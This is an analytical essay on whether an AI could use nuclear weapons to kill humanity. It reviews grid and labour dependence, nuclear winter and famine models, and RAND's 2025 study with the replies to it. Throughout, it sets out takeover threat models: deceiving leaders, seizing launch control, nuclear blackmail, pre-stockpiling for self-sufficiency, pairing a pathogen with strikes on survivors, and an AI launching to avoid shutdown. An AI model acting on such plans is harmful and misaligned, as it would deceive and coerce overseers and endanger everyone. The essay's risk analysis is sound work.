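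Buildings offer considerable protection, though. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field about tenfold, and masonry and concrete would also help. Vermeer thinks the materials and designs used for large computing facilities may shield them particularly well. The grid is more exposed, because long cables pick up more energy and a slower part of the pulse could do catastrophic damage to transmission and distribution equipment. So an AI's processors might survive the pulse but lose their electricity supply.

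Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a field above three quarters of the maximum over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, and that covering the contiguous United States would take some 50 to 100 explosions. He considers the overall damage highly uncertain, and probably impossible to know without setting off a real pulse. A war fought mainly with warheads that explode near the ground would not produce pulses on this scale. An AI planning a launch could therefore expect serious problems with its power supply but could not calculate their extent.

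Skilled labour might be the hardest thing to replace. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Nobody has counted them, and she would like someone to map the whole chain. After a nuclear war, many of these people would be dead, and the survivors would be looking for food and shelter. Those who knew that an AI had fired the missiles would be unlikely to return to work repairing its power supply.

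### An AI that can manage alone

A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* points out that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would presumably have secured its independence already, because one that capable would be unlikely to make the obvious and fatal mistake of killing people it still needed.

Cotra defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how such a population might come about. AI systems would first design machines and direct people in building them. Later, general-purpose robots would extract materials, assemble more robots, and build the factories and power plants needed to produce more chips.

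Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon this could happen. In January 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance below ten per cent even within twenty years. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he gives a ten or twenty per cent chance that it never happens. He thinks robots will long remain too fragile, too costly to repair and too clumsy with their hands, while Cotra thinks their main weakness is their software, which is improving quickly.

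Both are talking about a world at peace. An AI that could run the world's mines and chip factories without people could withstand the loss of engineers, but it would still lose those facilities if they burned. Turchin recognises this, so he says the AI would need hidden data centres and large numbers of autonomous robots that can survive any retaliation. Vermeer also says that shielded robots or backed-up systems might let an AI recover from an electromagnetic pulse. An AI would need these preparations before it could launch safely, and they go well beyond running a factory without staff.

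An AI might also survive by putting its industry out of reach. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that machines could gradually build an industrial base in space, and argues that they could become less dependent on human-controlled resources in stages. It estimates that this would take several decades to a century, so this route would not help an AI that meant to launch soon.

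The AI might also get by with much less than a modern economy. In forum debates about how long AI could outlast people, some writers have imagined a few robots running on solar panels and spare chips from abandoned data centres. The robots would not need to match today's chip industry. They could take as long as they needed, using slower methods that people reject as too expensive. Sceptics reply that each robot built from scrap would probably be worse than the last, and that the originals would wear out before the new ones could make a chip. Nuclear war would leave fewer parts to scavenge, and probably armed survivors competing for them. An AI might take this chance if it had to, but it would do better to wait until its survival no longer depended on luck.

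A reader of the AI Impacts blog complains, more fairly, that the post lists an AI's difficulties without trying to solve them from the AI's point of view. The reader suggests imagining a human with the influence an AI might soon have, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without people. The officer could start by stockpiling spare parts and buying generators, neither of which would look suspicious.

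### An AI that launches anyway

AI Impacts assumes that the AI has long-term goals, because an AI pursuing a goal over centuries needs to survive, or at least leave behind something that shares its goals. An AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would also have less reason to kill everyone, since the usual argument for a takeover is that controlling resources helps with almost any long-term goal.

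That reply applies only to AIs that would kill people to get resources, and WOPR, for example, would not. The risk of destroying itself would also not deter an AI whose operators were about to shut it down anyway. AI Impacts concedes that people sometimes commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar.

An incompetent AI is perhaps the greater worry. Another commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, looking for the weakest system that could do the most harm, imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, a program that a user instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and seizes enough computing, communications and power to do terrible damage. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to contact the technicians, but nobody answers and the phones don't work. The commenter compares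 this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. An AI like this could exist well before a superintelligence, and it wouldn't be deterred from a self-defeating launch if it didn't realise the launch was self-defeating.

Lo and Zhao's (2026) formal model of dependence, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, leaves the same gap. In the model, human and AI populations affect each other's growth. AI systems of the same type can all fail together, and at first they rely on people to restore them. If the human population shrinks, fewer people can restore them, so AI numbers fall and AI does less harm. Under the model's assumptions, AI that cannot restore itself never drives the human population to zero. This protection can disappear once AI can recover alone. Even before then, it works through gradual changes in both populations, and a nuclear launch would be over long before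 those changes could begin.

### Threats and limited strikes

Both posts are mainly about an AI killing everyone, but an AI that needs people could threaten them instead. AI Impacts briefly considers an AI that enslaves or persuades the workers it depends on, and thinks this would be hard because the workers are so numerous and widely spread. Nuclear blackmail like Colossus's would make it easier, because governments would give the workers their orders.

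Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, explains why an AI's dependence on people may not protect them from this. In bargaining, each side can count on getting only what it would have if the talks failed. If people's situation before AI was worth *b* to them, and a conflict would destroy a fraction *δ* of that value, they can count on only (1 − *δ*)*b*. Mohseni's model is not specifically about missiles, but a believable nuclear threat would push *δ* towards 1. The AI would still have to leave people enough to keep the power stations and factories working, but it could leave them worse off than they were before.

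People could also threaten to stop doing the work that the AI depended on. An AI that answered a general strike by destroying every city would destroy itself too, so governments might decide that it was bluffing. The threat of a limited nuclear attack would be easier to believe. The AI would lose little by destroying one city if it needed nothing there, and doing so would make its next threat more convincing.

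How much an AI could destroy without endangering itself depends on how many people it still needs. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could keep an AI going. Lee doubts the number will fall that far while distant mines and cables still need human workers, and thinks even a society directed entirely by AI would need far more than a thousand. If Cotra is right, an AI could survive carrying out most of its threats well before it could do without people altogether.

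## Ord and the nuclear winter models on whether nuclear war could kill everyone

An AI that no longer needed human workers could carry out its largest nuclear threat and survive. Whether that would kill everyone depends on fires, weather and food. Most people who have studied the question were considering wars between states, so their answers need some adjustment to apply to an AI.

The best-known figures come from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 10 from misaligned AI. He defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. This includes permanent disempowerment and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so neither figure is an estimate of extinction alone.

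In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explains how he reached both numbers. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent, and the chance of such a war ending humanity's potential at about 2 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000. His AI figure combines a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity with a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of their future.

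In the seized arsenal scenario the AI has already decided to start the war, so the 5 per cent chance of war no longer applies and only Ord's 2 per cent remains. That is twenty times his overall risk figure for nuclear war, but a tenth of the chance he gives to a bad outcome once a superhuman AI exists.

Ord expected to find a higher risk when he began his research. He was influenced most by the views of the people now working on nuclear winter, who don't claim it could cause extinction and, if asked, say they can't see how it would. He would have expected these specialists to hold the most extreme views. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who helped develop the theory in the 1980s, did think nuclear winter could kill everyone.

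Ord also finds it hard to explain how the disaster would reach everywhere. New Zealand is not an important target, and like south-eastern Australia it has long coasts for fishing. New Zealanders might be unable to buy microprocessors from China, but he sees no clear reason why their industrial society would collapse. He sets aside radioactive fallout, the main fear for much of the Cold War, because even the peak arsenals couldn't have produced enough to threaten extinction.

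Ord's remaining worry is about effects that nobody has modelled. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone suggested nuclear winter, and there may be other mechanisms that scientists haven't noticed. A calculation of who would live is also stronger evidence of human survival than a specialist's failure to think of a way for everyone to die.

### From warheads to soot

Any such calculation has many steps. Warheads set cities on fire, the fires give off soot, and some of the soot reaches the stratosphere, where it blocks sunlight. The ground cools, harvests fail and people starve. A National Academies committee reviewed all these steps for the US Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It ran no models of its own, and its remit excluded fallout. The committee found that uncertainty accumulates from step to step and is largest for the fires at the start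 and the responses of ecosystems and societies at the end.

In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) modeled a severe case in which the two countries hit urban areas with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, nearly seven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They say that the choice of weapons and targets is the greatest uncertainty in the subject, and that research can't reduce it. The largest of the National Academies' four scenarios has 2,000 warheads. The committee thinks a state would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, though it allows that the true number could be much higher or lower. It also wants future studies to include targets outside cities.

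Those more modest assumptions reflect how governments plan to fight. An AI trying to kill people would have no reason to hold back half its weapons, and it could pick the cities that would burn best. The severe case therefore fits the seized arsenal scenario better than an ordinary war, if the AI controls both countries' weapons or can provoke the second country into firing everything it has.

Researchers are unsure how much of a city would burn. The heat of a nuclear explosion starts fires, but the blast that follows can blow some of them out and start others by wrecking buildings. Rubble burns differently from standing buildings, and researchers don't understand the differences well. The fires of the Second World War may not show how a city would burn today, because building materials and safety standards have changed. The committee also found that researchers know much less about the fuel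 in cities and suburbs than in forests.

Coupe and colleagues started from an earlier estimate rather than simulating any of this themselves. It held that 4,400 such weapons would put 180 teragrams (Tg), or 180 million tonnes, of soot into the upper atmosphere. Following a 2007 study, they rounded this down to 150 Tg to allow for rain washing more of it out. They then added the 150 Tg to their climate model over one week in May, spread evenly over the United States and Russia at about the height where airliners fly. The simulation shows what 150 Tg of soot would do, but doesn't test whether a war would produce that much.

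### The dispute over how high the soot would rise

The height the soot reaches matters because rain clears it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere has no rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years.

Two groups of scientists disagree about whether the smoke would reach the stratosphere. Most of their argument concerns a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. The climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Toon belong to the group that expects severe cooling. That group's *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) argued that modern cities contain a lot of fuel and that sunlight would heat the dark smoke and lift it high into the stratosphere. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills and colleagues, 2014) put the soot at about 5 Tg. In its model,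 the soot in the stratosphere took 8.7 years to fall to 37 per cent of its starting amount. The soot also destroyed 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone over populated areas, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet light.

The other group works at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, steps that the earlier work had assumed. Their fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not very far below 5 Tg, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter, and the measurable effects on global temperature ended within five years.

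They also ran their climate model with 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and got a climate response similar to that in the earlier studies. So the two groups largely agree about how soot at that altitude affects the climate. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack on a dense city.

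Robock and others published a critical comment on the Los Alamos paper, and the Los Alamos team replied in 2019. A third team tested the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), modelling individual fire plumes and feeding their soot into a climate model. According to ZME Science, the team found that the planet would cool by 1 to 1.5 °C if dense city centres burned, and by little or nothing if only suburbs did. Both earlier results could therefore be roughly right, for different cities. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) still describes scientists as divided.

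Real fires give the Robock and Toon group some support. In August 2017, sunlight heated the smoke from a forest fire in British Columbia, and it rose from about 12 kilometres to above 20 within a few weeks. Such smoke does climb once it is high enough, but the forest fire doesn't show whether a burning city would lift its soot to 12 kilometres.

The Los Alamos result also does not show that a war between the United States and Russia would be mild. It covers a hundred small weapons, and the full-scale scenario has 44 times as many, each several times as powerful. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher who writes about catastrophic risks, finds the Los Alamos side more convincing but regrets that it has published no analysis of a full-scale war, which is the case that matters for extinction.

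### How many people the remaining food would support

Coupe and colleagues found that 150 Tg of soot would lower the average temperature at the Earth's surface by more than 8 °C, compared with about 5 °C in the last ice age. Much of the Northern Hemisphere would stay below freezing in summer. A 2007 model gave similar results, even though only the newer model let soot particles clump together and fall out sooner. This suggests the cooling isn't a quirk of one model. But both models assumed the same war and nearly the same amount of soot, so their agreement isn't evidence for those assumptions.

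In 2022 Robock, Toon and a group of crop and fishery modellers extended the calculation to deaths. They put the simulated weather for six soot loads into models of maize, rice, wheat, soybeans and ocean fish. Assuming that countries had stopped trading food, they worked out how many calories each would have in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food. The table assumes that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead, and that some people get 1,911 calories a day while the rest get nothing. Figures for people are in millions, and the last column is a subtraction from the 2010 population of the countries studied, 6.7 billion.

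| Soot (Tg) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food at end of year 2 | Still fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 | 6,445 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 | 5,774 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 | 5,274 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 | 4,619 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 | 4,188 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 | 1,359 |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war between the United States and Russia, with attacks on China, Japan and several European countries as well.

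The end of trade, rather than soot, causes some of the hunger in the table. With normal 2010 harvests, a halt to trade alone would leave about 5 per cent of people, or some 350 million, without enough food. The number in the first row is lower only because people in that case eat grain that would otherwise go to animals.

In the 150 Tg row, soot cools the world's farmland by up to 14.8 °C. The calories available as food fall by about 77 per cent worldwide in the second year, with losses close to total in the United States, Russia and China. The remaining food feeds 1,359 million of the original 6,700 million people, or about 20 per cent.

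The bombs would kill another 360 million people, but the study doesn't subtract them from the population that needs food. About 1 billion people, or 15 per cent of the original population, would be alive and fed at the end of the second year if everyone killed by the bombs would otherwise have been fed, and about 1.36 billion if they would all have starved anyway. The world now has more than 8 billion people, but a larger population would not make frozen fields produce more food, so most of the extra people would die too.

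Australia does best because its temperatures stay suitable for wheat, which would supply almost half its calories once trade stopped. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Both would probably receive many refugees.

The estimate of a billion survivors covers only the first two years, but harvests are at their worst in the third and fourth, and the cold lasts for more than a decade. The study also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and the effect of extra ultraviolet light on crops. Its assumption of perfect rationing is optimistic, since people would share food with relatives who could not be saved, or fight over it.

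Other omissions make the result too bleak. Farmers could switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and people could eat seaweed, mushrooms or protein made by bacteria that feed on methane. The researchers doubt that anyone could make all these changes in time for the second year. But even a modest amount of such food could matter a great deal to a small population.

### Uncertain models and survivors

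People who argue that a nuclear war would not cause extinction often claim both that the nuclear winter models are uncertain and that many people would survive even in the most severe models. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

Uncertainty about the models, or even distrust of all of them, is a poor reason on its own to expect survivors. If researchers don't know how much soot a burning city produces, the true amount could be higher or lower than they assumed. The Los Alamos simulations give a reason to expect less soot in one kind of war, but that more specific claim needs its own defence.

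The case against extinction rests mainly on the second claim, which doesn't depend on Los Alamos being right. Even if the severe studies are correct, a billion or more people would still have food after two years. For everyone to die, those studies would have to be overestimating the food supply for years in nearly every place where people can get food.

The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs put tens of thousands of teragrams of soot into the atmosphere, more than a hundred times as much as the worst case in the table. Some mammals survived, but most of them were small and needed far less food than a person does.

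### Why small groups might persist

Ladish's *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the chance that a full-scale war between major powers would cause extinction below 1 per cent. He considers direct destruction, radiation and climate effects as possible causes, and thinks the first two pose little risk. The world had about 14,000 warheads when he wrote, compared with 70,000 at the height of the Cold War.

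Ladish expects some populations to survive even the most severe nuclear winter, because people tolerate large temperature changes better than most other mammals and have technology to help them. He also thinks that the Robock group's model probably overestimates the cooling, and that war planners know about nuclear winter and can choose their targets with it in mind. That last argument would not help if the targets were chosen by an AI that wanted everyone dead, since it could use the same studies to produce as much soot as possible.

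Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied how civilisation might collapse, considers a hypothetical catastrophe that leaves far fewer survivors than any of these models predict. It kills 99.99 per cent of humanity, wrecks much of the world's infrastructure and temporarily changes the climate. Her example combines a worse nuclear winter with biological weapons. That would leave 800,000 people, fewer than a thousandth of the number still fed in the 150 Tg case. She still thinks humanity would be fairly unlikely to die out within about a generation as a direct result.

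Rodriguez argues that when most people die quickly, they leave behind food and tools that the survivors can use. One month's food for 8 billion people would feed 800,000 for more than 800 years if it never spoiled and they could reach all of it. Most of it would spoil or be out of reach, but the survivors would need only enough to last until they could farm and fish. She expects many more people to die in the years after the collapse, but she doesn't expect life expectancy or the birth rate to fall far enough to end the species.

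This is careful guesswork, as she acknowledges. No industrial population has ever lost 99.99 per cent of its members, and the survivors' chances would depend on whether they lived together near usable land or were scattered in tiny groups. The argument is also stronger for a famine than for a continuing war, because survivors hiding from an enemy can't easily fish, plant crops or search warehouses.

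At the optimistic extreme, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* puts the near-term chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year. Ord's estimate, spread evenly over a century, is more than a million times higher, although it also covers collapses without recovery. A figure as low as the paper's is hard to believe because the calculation behind it could be wrong. If there were even a one in a million chance that the calculation had missed something that would make extinction likely, that possibility would account for most of the risk. Ord worries about this kind of omission, a mechanism that nobody has discovered yet.

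### Growing arsenals, later disasters and failed recovery

These arguments are about current arsenals. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeats that scientists know of no way for an all-out war with current weapons to cause extinction, but adds that arsenals will probably grow, perhaps by a lot. The United States and Russia could not renew their last major arms control treaty, New START, when it ran out in February 2026. Ord had already told Wiblin and colleagues that a future arms race might produce ten or a hundred times as many weapons, for instance if each side expected to lose most of them in a first strike. Even fallout might then threaten the species. Ladish makes a similar exception for much larger arsenals or new kinds of warhead.

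A war could also lead to extinction less directly. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agrees that the direct risk is very small, and thinks even Ord's figure is too high, but argues that most of the danger is indirect. Desperate governments might release other weapons, or a terrible regime might take power during the chaos and never lose it. In a reply to *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, one reader objects that others will reduce Ladish's conclusion to the claim that nuclear war hardly matters for humanity's long-term future, when nobody has a good estimate of the total risk.

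Survivors might also fail to rebuild. Ord has heard some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9 per cent and others put the chance of failure at 90 per cent, with very little evidence on either side. He finds the pessimistic figure hard to accept because civilisation arose independently more than five times. History is less reassuring about industry, because the industrial revolution happened only once and much of the most accessible fuel has since been burned. If survivors farmed but never industrialised again, and died out before recovering, Ord's definition would count that as an existential catastrophe. However, the war would not have killed everyone at the time, and the failure to reindustrialise would not by itself be disempowerment.

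If a hostile AI launched the weapons, the survivors might well lose control of their future too. Ord, Ladish and Rodriguez mostly picture survivors threatened mainly by cold and hunger. In Turchin's plan, the AI fires its missiles and then sends drones to hunt the survivors, and RAND's 2025 study of AI and extinction also considers deliberate follow-up attacks. An AI that still had a power supply, robots and factories might not need to kill the survivors. A billion hungry people, most of them without a working government, would find it very hard to take back control, and the AI could rule them without causing extinction.

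## RAND's 2025 test of an AI that uses nuclear weapons to cause extinction

In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In it, three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examined whether an AI could use nuclear weapons to kill everyone. Studies of whether nuclear war could cause human extinction usually assume that states are fighting it. Vermeer described the project for a wider public the same month in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

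RAND (2024) had already assessed AI and nuclear war for the US Department of Homeland Security, but as separate hazards, alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and climate change. In the new project, the AI could use some of the other hazards as weapons.

### A hypothesis the team tried to refute

The RAND team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis, which would take only one convincing scenario.

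Vermeer says the team preferred this to estimating a probability. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10 per cent, and the team doubted that such numbers were much use to policymakers. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They also assumed that the AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed, so their test mainly examined the effect in the seized arsenal scenario rather than the motive.

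This kind of test can refute the hypothesis but can't confirm it. If three people fail to think of a way to kill everyone, there may be no way, or they may have missed it. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a scenario that might well kill everyone isn't enough to refute it.

The team did the work on paper. The technology news site behind The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* calls it a wargame, but nobody played one. (RAND does run exercises of that kind. Vermeer is one of the authors of a report on a "robot insurgency" exercise, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, in *Infinite Potential*.)

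### Three routes to a launch

The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable, describes three ways AI could bring about the use of nuclear weapons. In one, a government deliberately puts AI models into the chain of people and systems that decides whether to launch, as the governments in *Colossus* and *The Terminator* do. The RAND team thinks this could happen in the near future.

An AI could also deceive the people who decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. The team distinguishes "soft" disinformation, messages about an adversary or a political system that persuade leaders they have to strike, from "hard" disinformation, false technical data such as a manipulated sensor signal. WOPR's imaginary Soviet bombers were hard disinformation, which a second sensor or a telephone call can expose. Soft disinformation has no comparable check, because a leader who has come to believe over several years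 that war is inevitable may read every sensor correctly and still order an attack.

The last route is unauthorised control. The team imagines a future in which nuclear safeguards have weakened, and expects an advanced AI to gain control through computer networks rather than by physically reaching the weapons.

The Sociable treats these routes as steps, so an AI would have to receive decision-making power, deceive the people who gave it that power, and gain access to the control systems. They make more sense as alternatives. If an AI deceived the President into ordering a launch, the order would be valid, and the AI would not need access to the control systems. An AI that already had launch authority would not need to deceive anyone.

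The team concluded that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, notes in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the team regards both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. According to the Observatory, the team stops short of calling them existential only because it thinks a single nuclear winter is unlikely to cause extinction. The conclusion therefore rests on the limits of what the weapons can do, and would stand even if every launch procedure failed.

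### What 12,000 warheads could not do

In his Scientific American article, Vermeer assumes the AI controls every nuclear weapon in the world, more than 12,000 warheads belonging to nine countries. This assumption favors the AI, because the total includes stored and retired warheads. He considers three ways the weapons could kill people and doesn't think any of them would kill everyone.

The explosions alone would kill too few people to cause extinction. To kill all 8.2 billion or so people alive, each of 12,000 warheads would have to kill about 680,000. In the war between the United States and Russia that the nuclear winter researchers modelled, 4,400 weapons killed 360 million people directly, or about 82,000 each. At that rate, 12,000 would kill just under a billion people, about an eighth of humanity. Some real warheads are larger than the ones in that study, but an AI would run out of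 big cities long before it had used all 12,000, and the remaining warheads would kill fewer people each.

Radioactive fallout would not finish the job, because there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland on Earth.

The remaining way the weapons could cause extinction is nuclear winter. Vermeer supposes that the AI aims at the places with the most fuel to burn, which answers the objection that human war planners would choose different targets. Even then, he writes, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a much smaller disaster might still kill every human, and nobody knows where that threshold lies. The estimates of how many people would still have food are better evidence, and they also suggest that some people would survive.

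Vermeer says only that the war would "most likely" fall short of extinction and would "probably" not kill every human being. His conclusion also depends on the number of warheads. In *The Future of Nuclear War*, Turchin complains that people who discuss global risks expect AI and biotechnology to improve enormously in the coming decades but still imagine nuclear war as a twentieth-century exchange between two superpowers. The RAND team's test partly does the same, because it allows for a more advanced AI and weaker safeguards in the future but counts today's warheads. An AI could have more warheads built, but it would then be making its own weapons, and it could probably make something more effective.

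### Disease and heat

Of the three methods the team examined, the missiles were the least able to cause extinction. Another method was an engineered disease. Vermeer points out that even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, about as many as survive Rodriguez's imagined catastrophe. He thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors. To leave only 5,000 alive, a disease would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million.

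The figure of 800,000 is misleading in two ways, one that makes humanity's survival look too likely and one that makes it look too unlikely. If the survivors were the one person in 10,000 who recovered, they would be scattered. A town of 10,000 would have one survivor, who might never meet another. A few thousand people might revive the species if they lived together, but might not if they were spread over several continents.

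However, the calculation assumes that everyone catches the disease. If just 1 per cent of people avoided infection, that would add 82 million survivors, a hundred times as many as the disease itself would spare. Many of them would live together on islands or in remote settlements, and would keep strangers away once they heard the news. The team therefore saw isolation, not the lethality of the disease, as the main obstacle. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made to kill nearly everyone it infected, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off. They could not say whether extinction by this route was likely, and they did not rule it out.

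Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if an AI sped it up, because people could retreat towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave no habitable place on Earth. According to The Sociable, the report calls this a "true extinction threat" that might refute the team's hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how an AI would be instrumental in causing it. The AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitoring, and a government attempting this would face much the same problem.

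Unlike the missiles, these methods reach remote places on their own. A disease multiplies as it spreads, and a gas mixes through the whole atmosphere. Each warhead explodes once, in one place, and the only worldwide effect is a winter that lasts for years rather than centuries. Someone in New Zealand with enough food might survive until a nuclear winter ended, but nobody could outlast a thousand years of lethal heat.

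### The four capabilities

The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to kill everyone by any of these methods:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching missiles or a network of chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover the plan too soon;
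4. the ability to survive and go on operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four capabilities. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. His reasons are that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen systems that can scheme and deceive.

The last capability is the self-sufficiency that AI Impacts thought would be so hard to achieve. The team adds that the AI would need it to finish killing people, not just to secure its own future, because it would still have to find and kill the survivors after society collapsed, and by then the power stations might have stopped. One speaker quoted in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a collection of arguments from debates about AI risk, goes further. The speaker expects AI to become superintelligent before it can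 sustain itself, and concludes that if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would live. Vermeer doesn't predict which would come first.

The team's claim about the first capability is more open to dispute. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic risk from AI can arise without hostility or an explicit intention to harm people, for example through misuse, failures within organisations, or competition that pushes developers to deploy a system too early. Part of the disagreement is about the outcome, since they count permanent disempowerment and the irreversible collapse of civilisation as catastrophic, as well as extinction.

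But even if extinction is the only outcome that counts, the AI needs the first capability, having extinction as a goal, because of the methods the team chose. An AI wouldn't hunt down the last isolated villages unless it wanted everyone dead. The AI in Bostrom's book, however, might kill everyone as a side effect of covering the planet with solar panels and factories. The team didn't include that scenario, so their work doesn't show that an AI needs extinction as its goal. Their claim is much more convincing for nuclear weapons. Even an AI that fired all of them would probably leave survivors, so one that fired some of them for another purpose would be very unlikely to cause extinction with them alone.

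### Missiles used on the survivors of something else

The team examined each method separately, but The Sociable quotes their remark that a capable enemy "might choose to employ multiple methods together". In their example, a disease would not have to remain more than 99 per cent lethal if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at any surviving population centres.

Nuclear missiles would be more dangerous if used against the survivors of a disease, because each warhead would have to kill far fewer people. Against the whole of humanity, each of 12,000 warheads would have to kill 680,000 people. If a disease had already killed 99 per cent, 82 million people would remain, or about 7,000 per warhead, and if it had killed 99.99 per cent, there would be fewer than 70 per warhead. Isolation would also protect people less from missiles than from infection, since an island community that is hard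 for a disease to reach is still easy to find on a map.

An attacker would still face serious difficulties. Small or moving groups of survivors would not be worth a warhead each, and there might be more groups than missiles. Nuclear winter would also be less deadly than in the usual scenario, because survivors could eat the leftover food that Rodriguez describes.

Timing the launch would be even harder. The AI could not know where people had survived until the disease had run its course, and by then the crews and technicians who looked after the missiles would mostly be dead. If it fired earlier, it would have to guess where the survivors would be. Only an AI with its own maintenance robots and a good view of the ground could wait, and an AI with such robots might not need the missiles. In Turchin's scenario, the AI avoids part of this problem by firing at bunkers and other countries' forces,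 whose positions it could know in advance.

According to The Sociable, the team also thinks that a viable population could survive the attack and still face a high risk of extinction, because a smaller and poorer humanity would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. This seems slightly at odds with Vermeer's confidence that a few thousand people could revive the species. Both could be true if the few thousand needed several centuries to recover and another disaster might strike before then.

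The RAND team are among the few writers to have examined the nuclear scenario directly and explained their conclusions. They reject the idea that missiles alone could cause extinction, but they still list missiles as a way to kill the remaining survivors.

### The Observatory's reply

A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply that first criticized the method. It objected that the team gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to missiles, pathogens and greenhouse gases. In the Observatory's view, the researchers had tried to predict what something much cleverer than themselves would do. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument. This is a fair objection to any general claim that AI can't cause extinction, but it weakens the finding about nuclear weapons much less, because a warhead releases the same energy however clever the AI's plan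 is.

The Observatory's other objection is that the team measured the wrong thing. People who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers attacked Rotterdam and killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with about 9 million inhabitants, surrendered because further resistance looked pointless. By this count, killing about 0.01 per cent of the population made the rest give up. An AI might do the same, and once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

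The Observatory thinks an AI might need even less force than that. It could manipulate what people believe through social and traditional media, so that they never tried to resist. It could also steal money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed. The Observatory admits that all this is speculative and that no calculation could settle the matter.

One commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replied that this changes the question. RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction, and was not reassuring anyone about the horrors of nuclear war. The commenter added that losing control to an AI would not make it any easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. The commenter also asked for an actual strategy, since even a superhuman AI would have limited tools, and a counterexample would be the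 obvious way to refute RAND.

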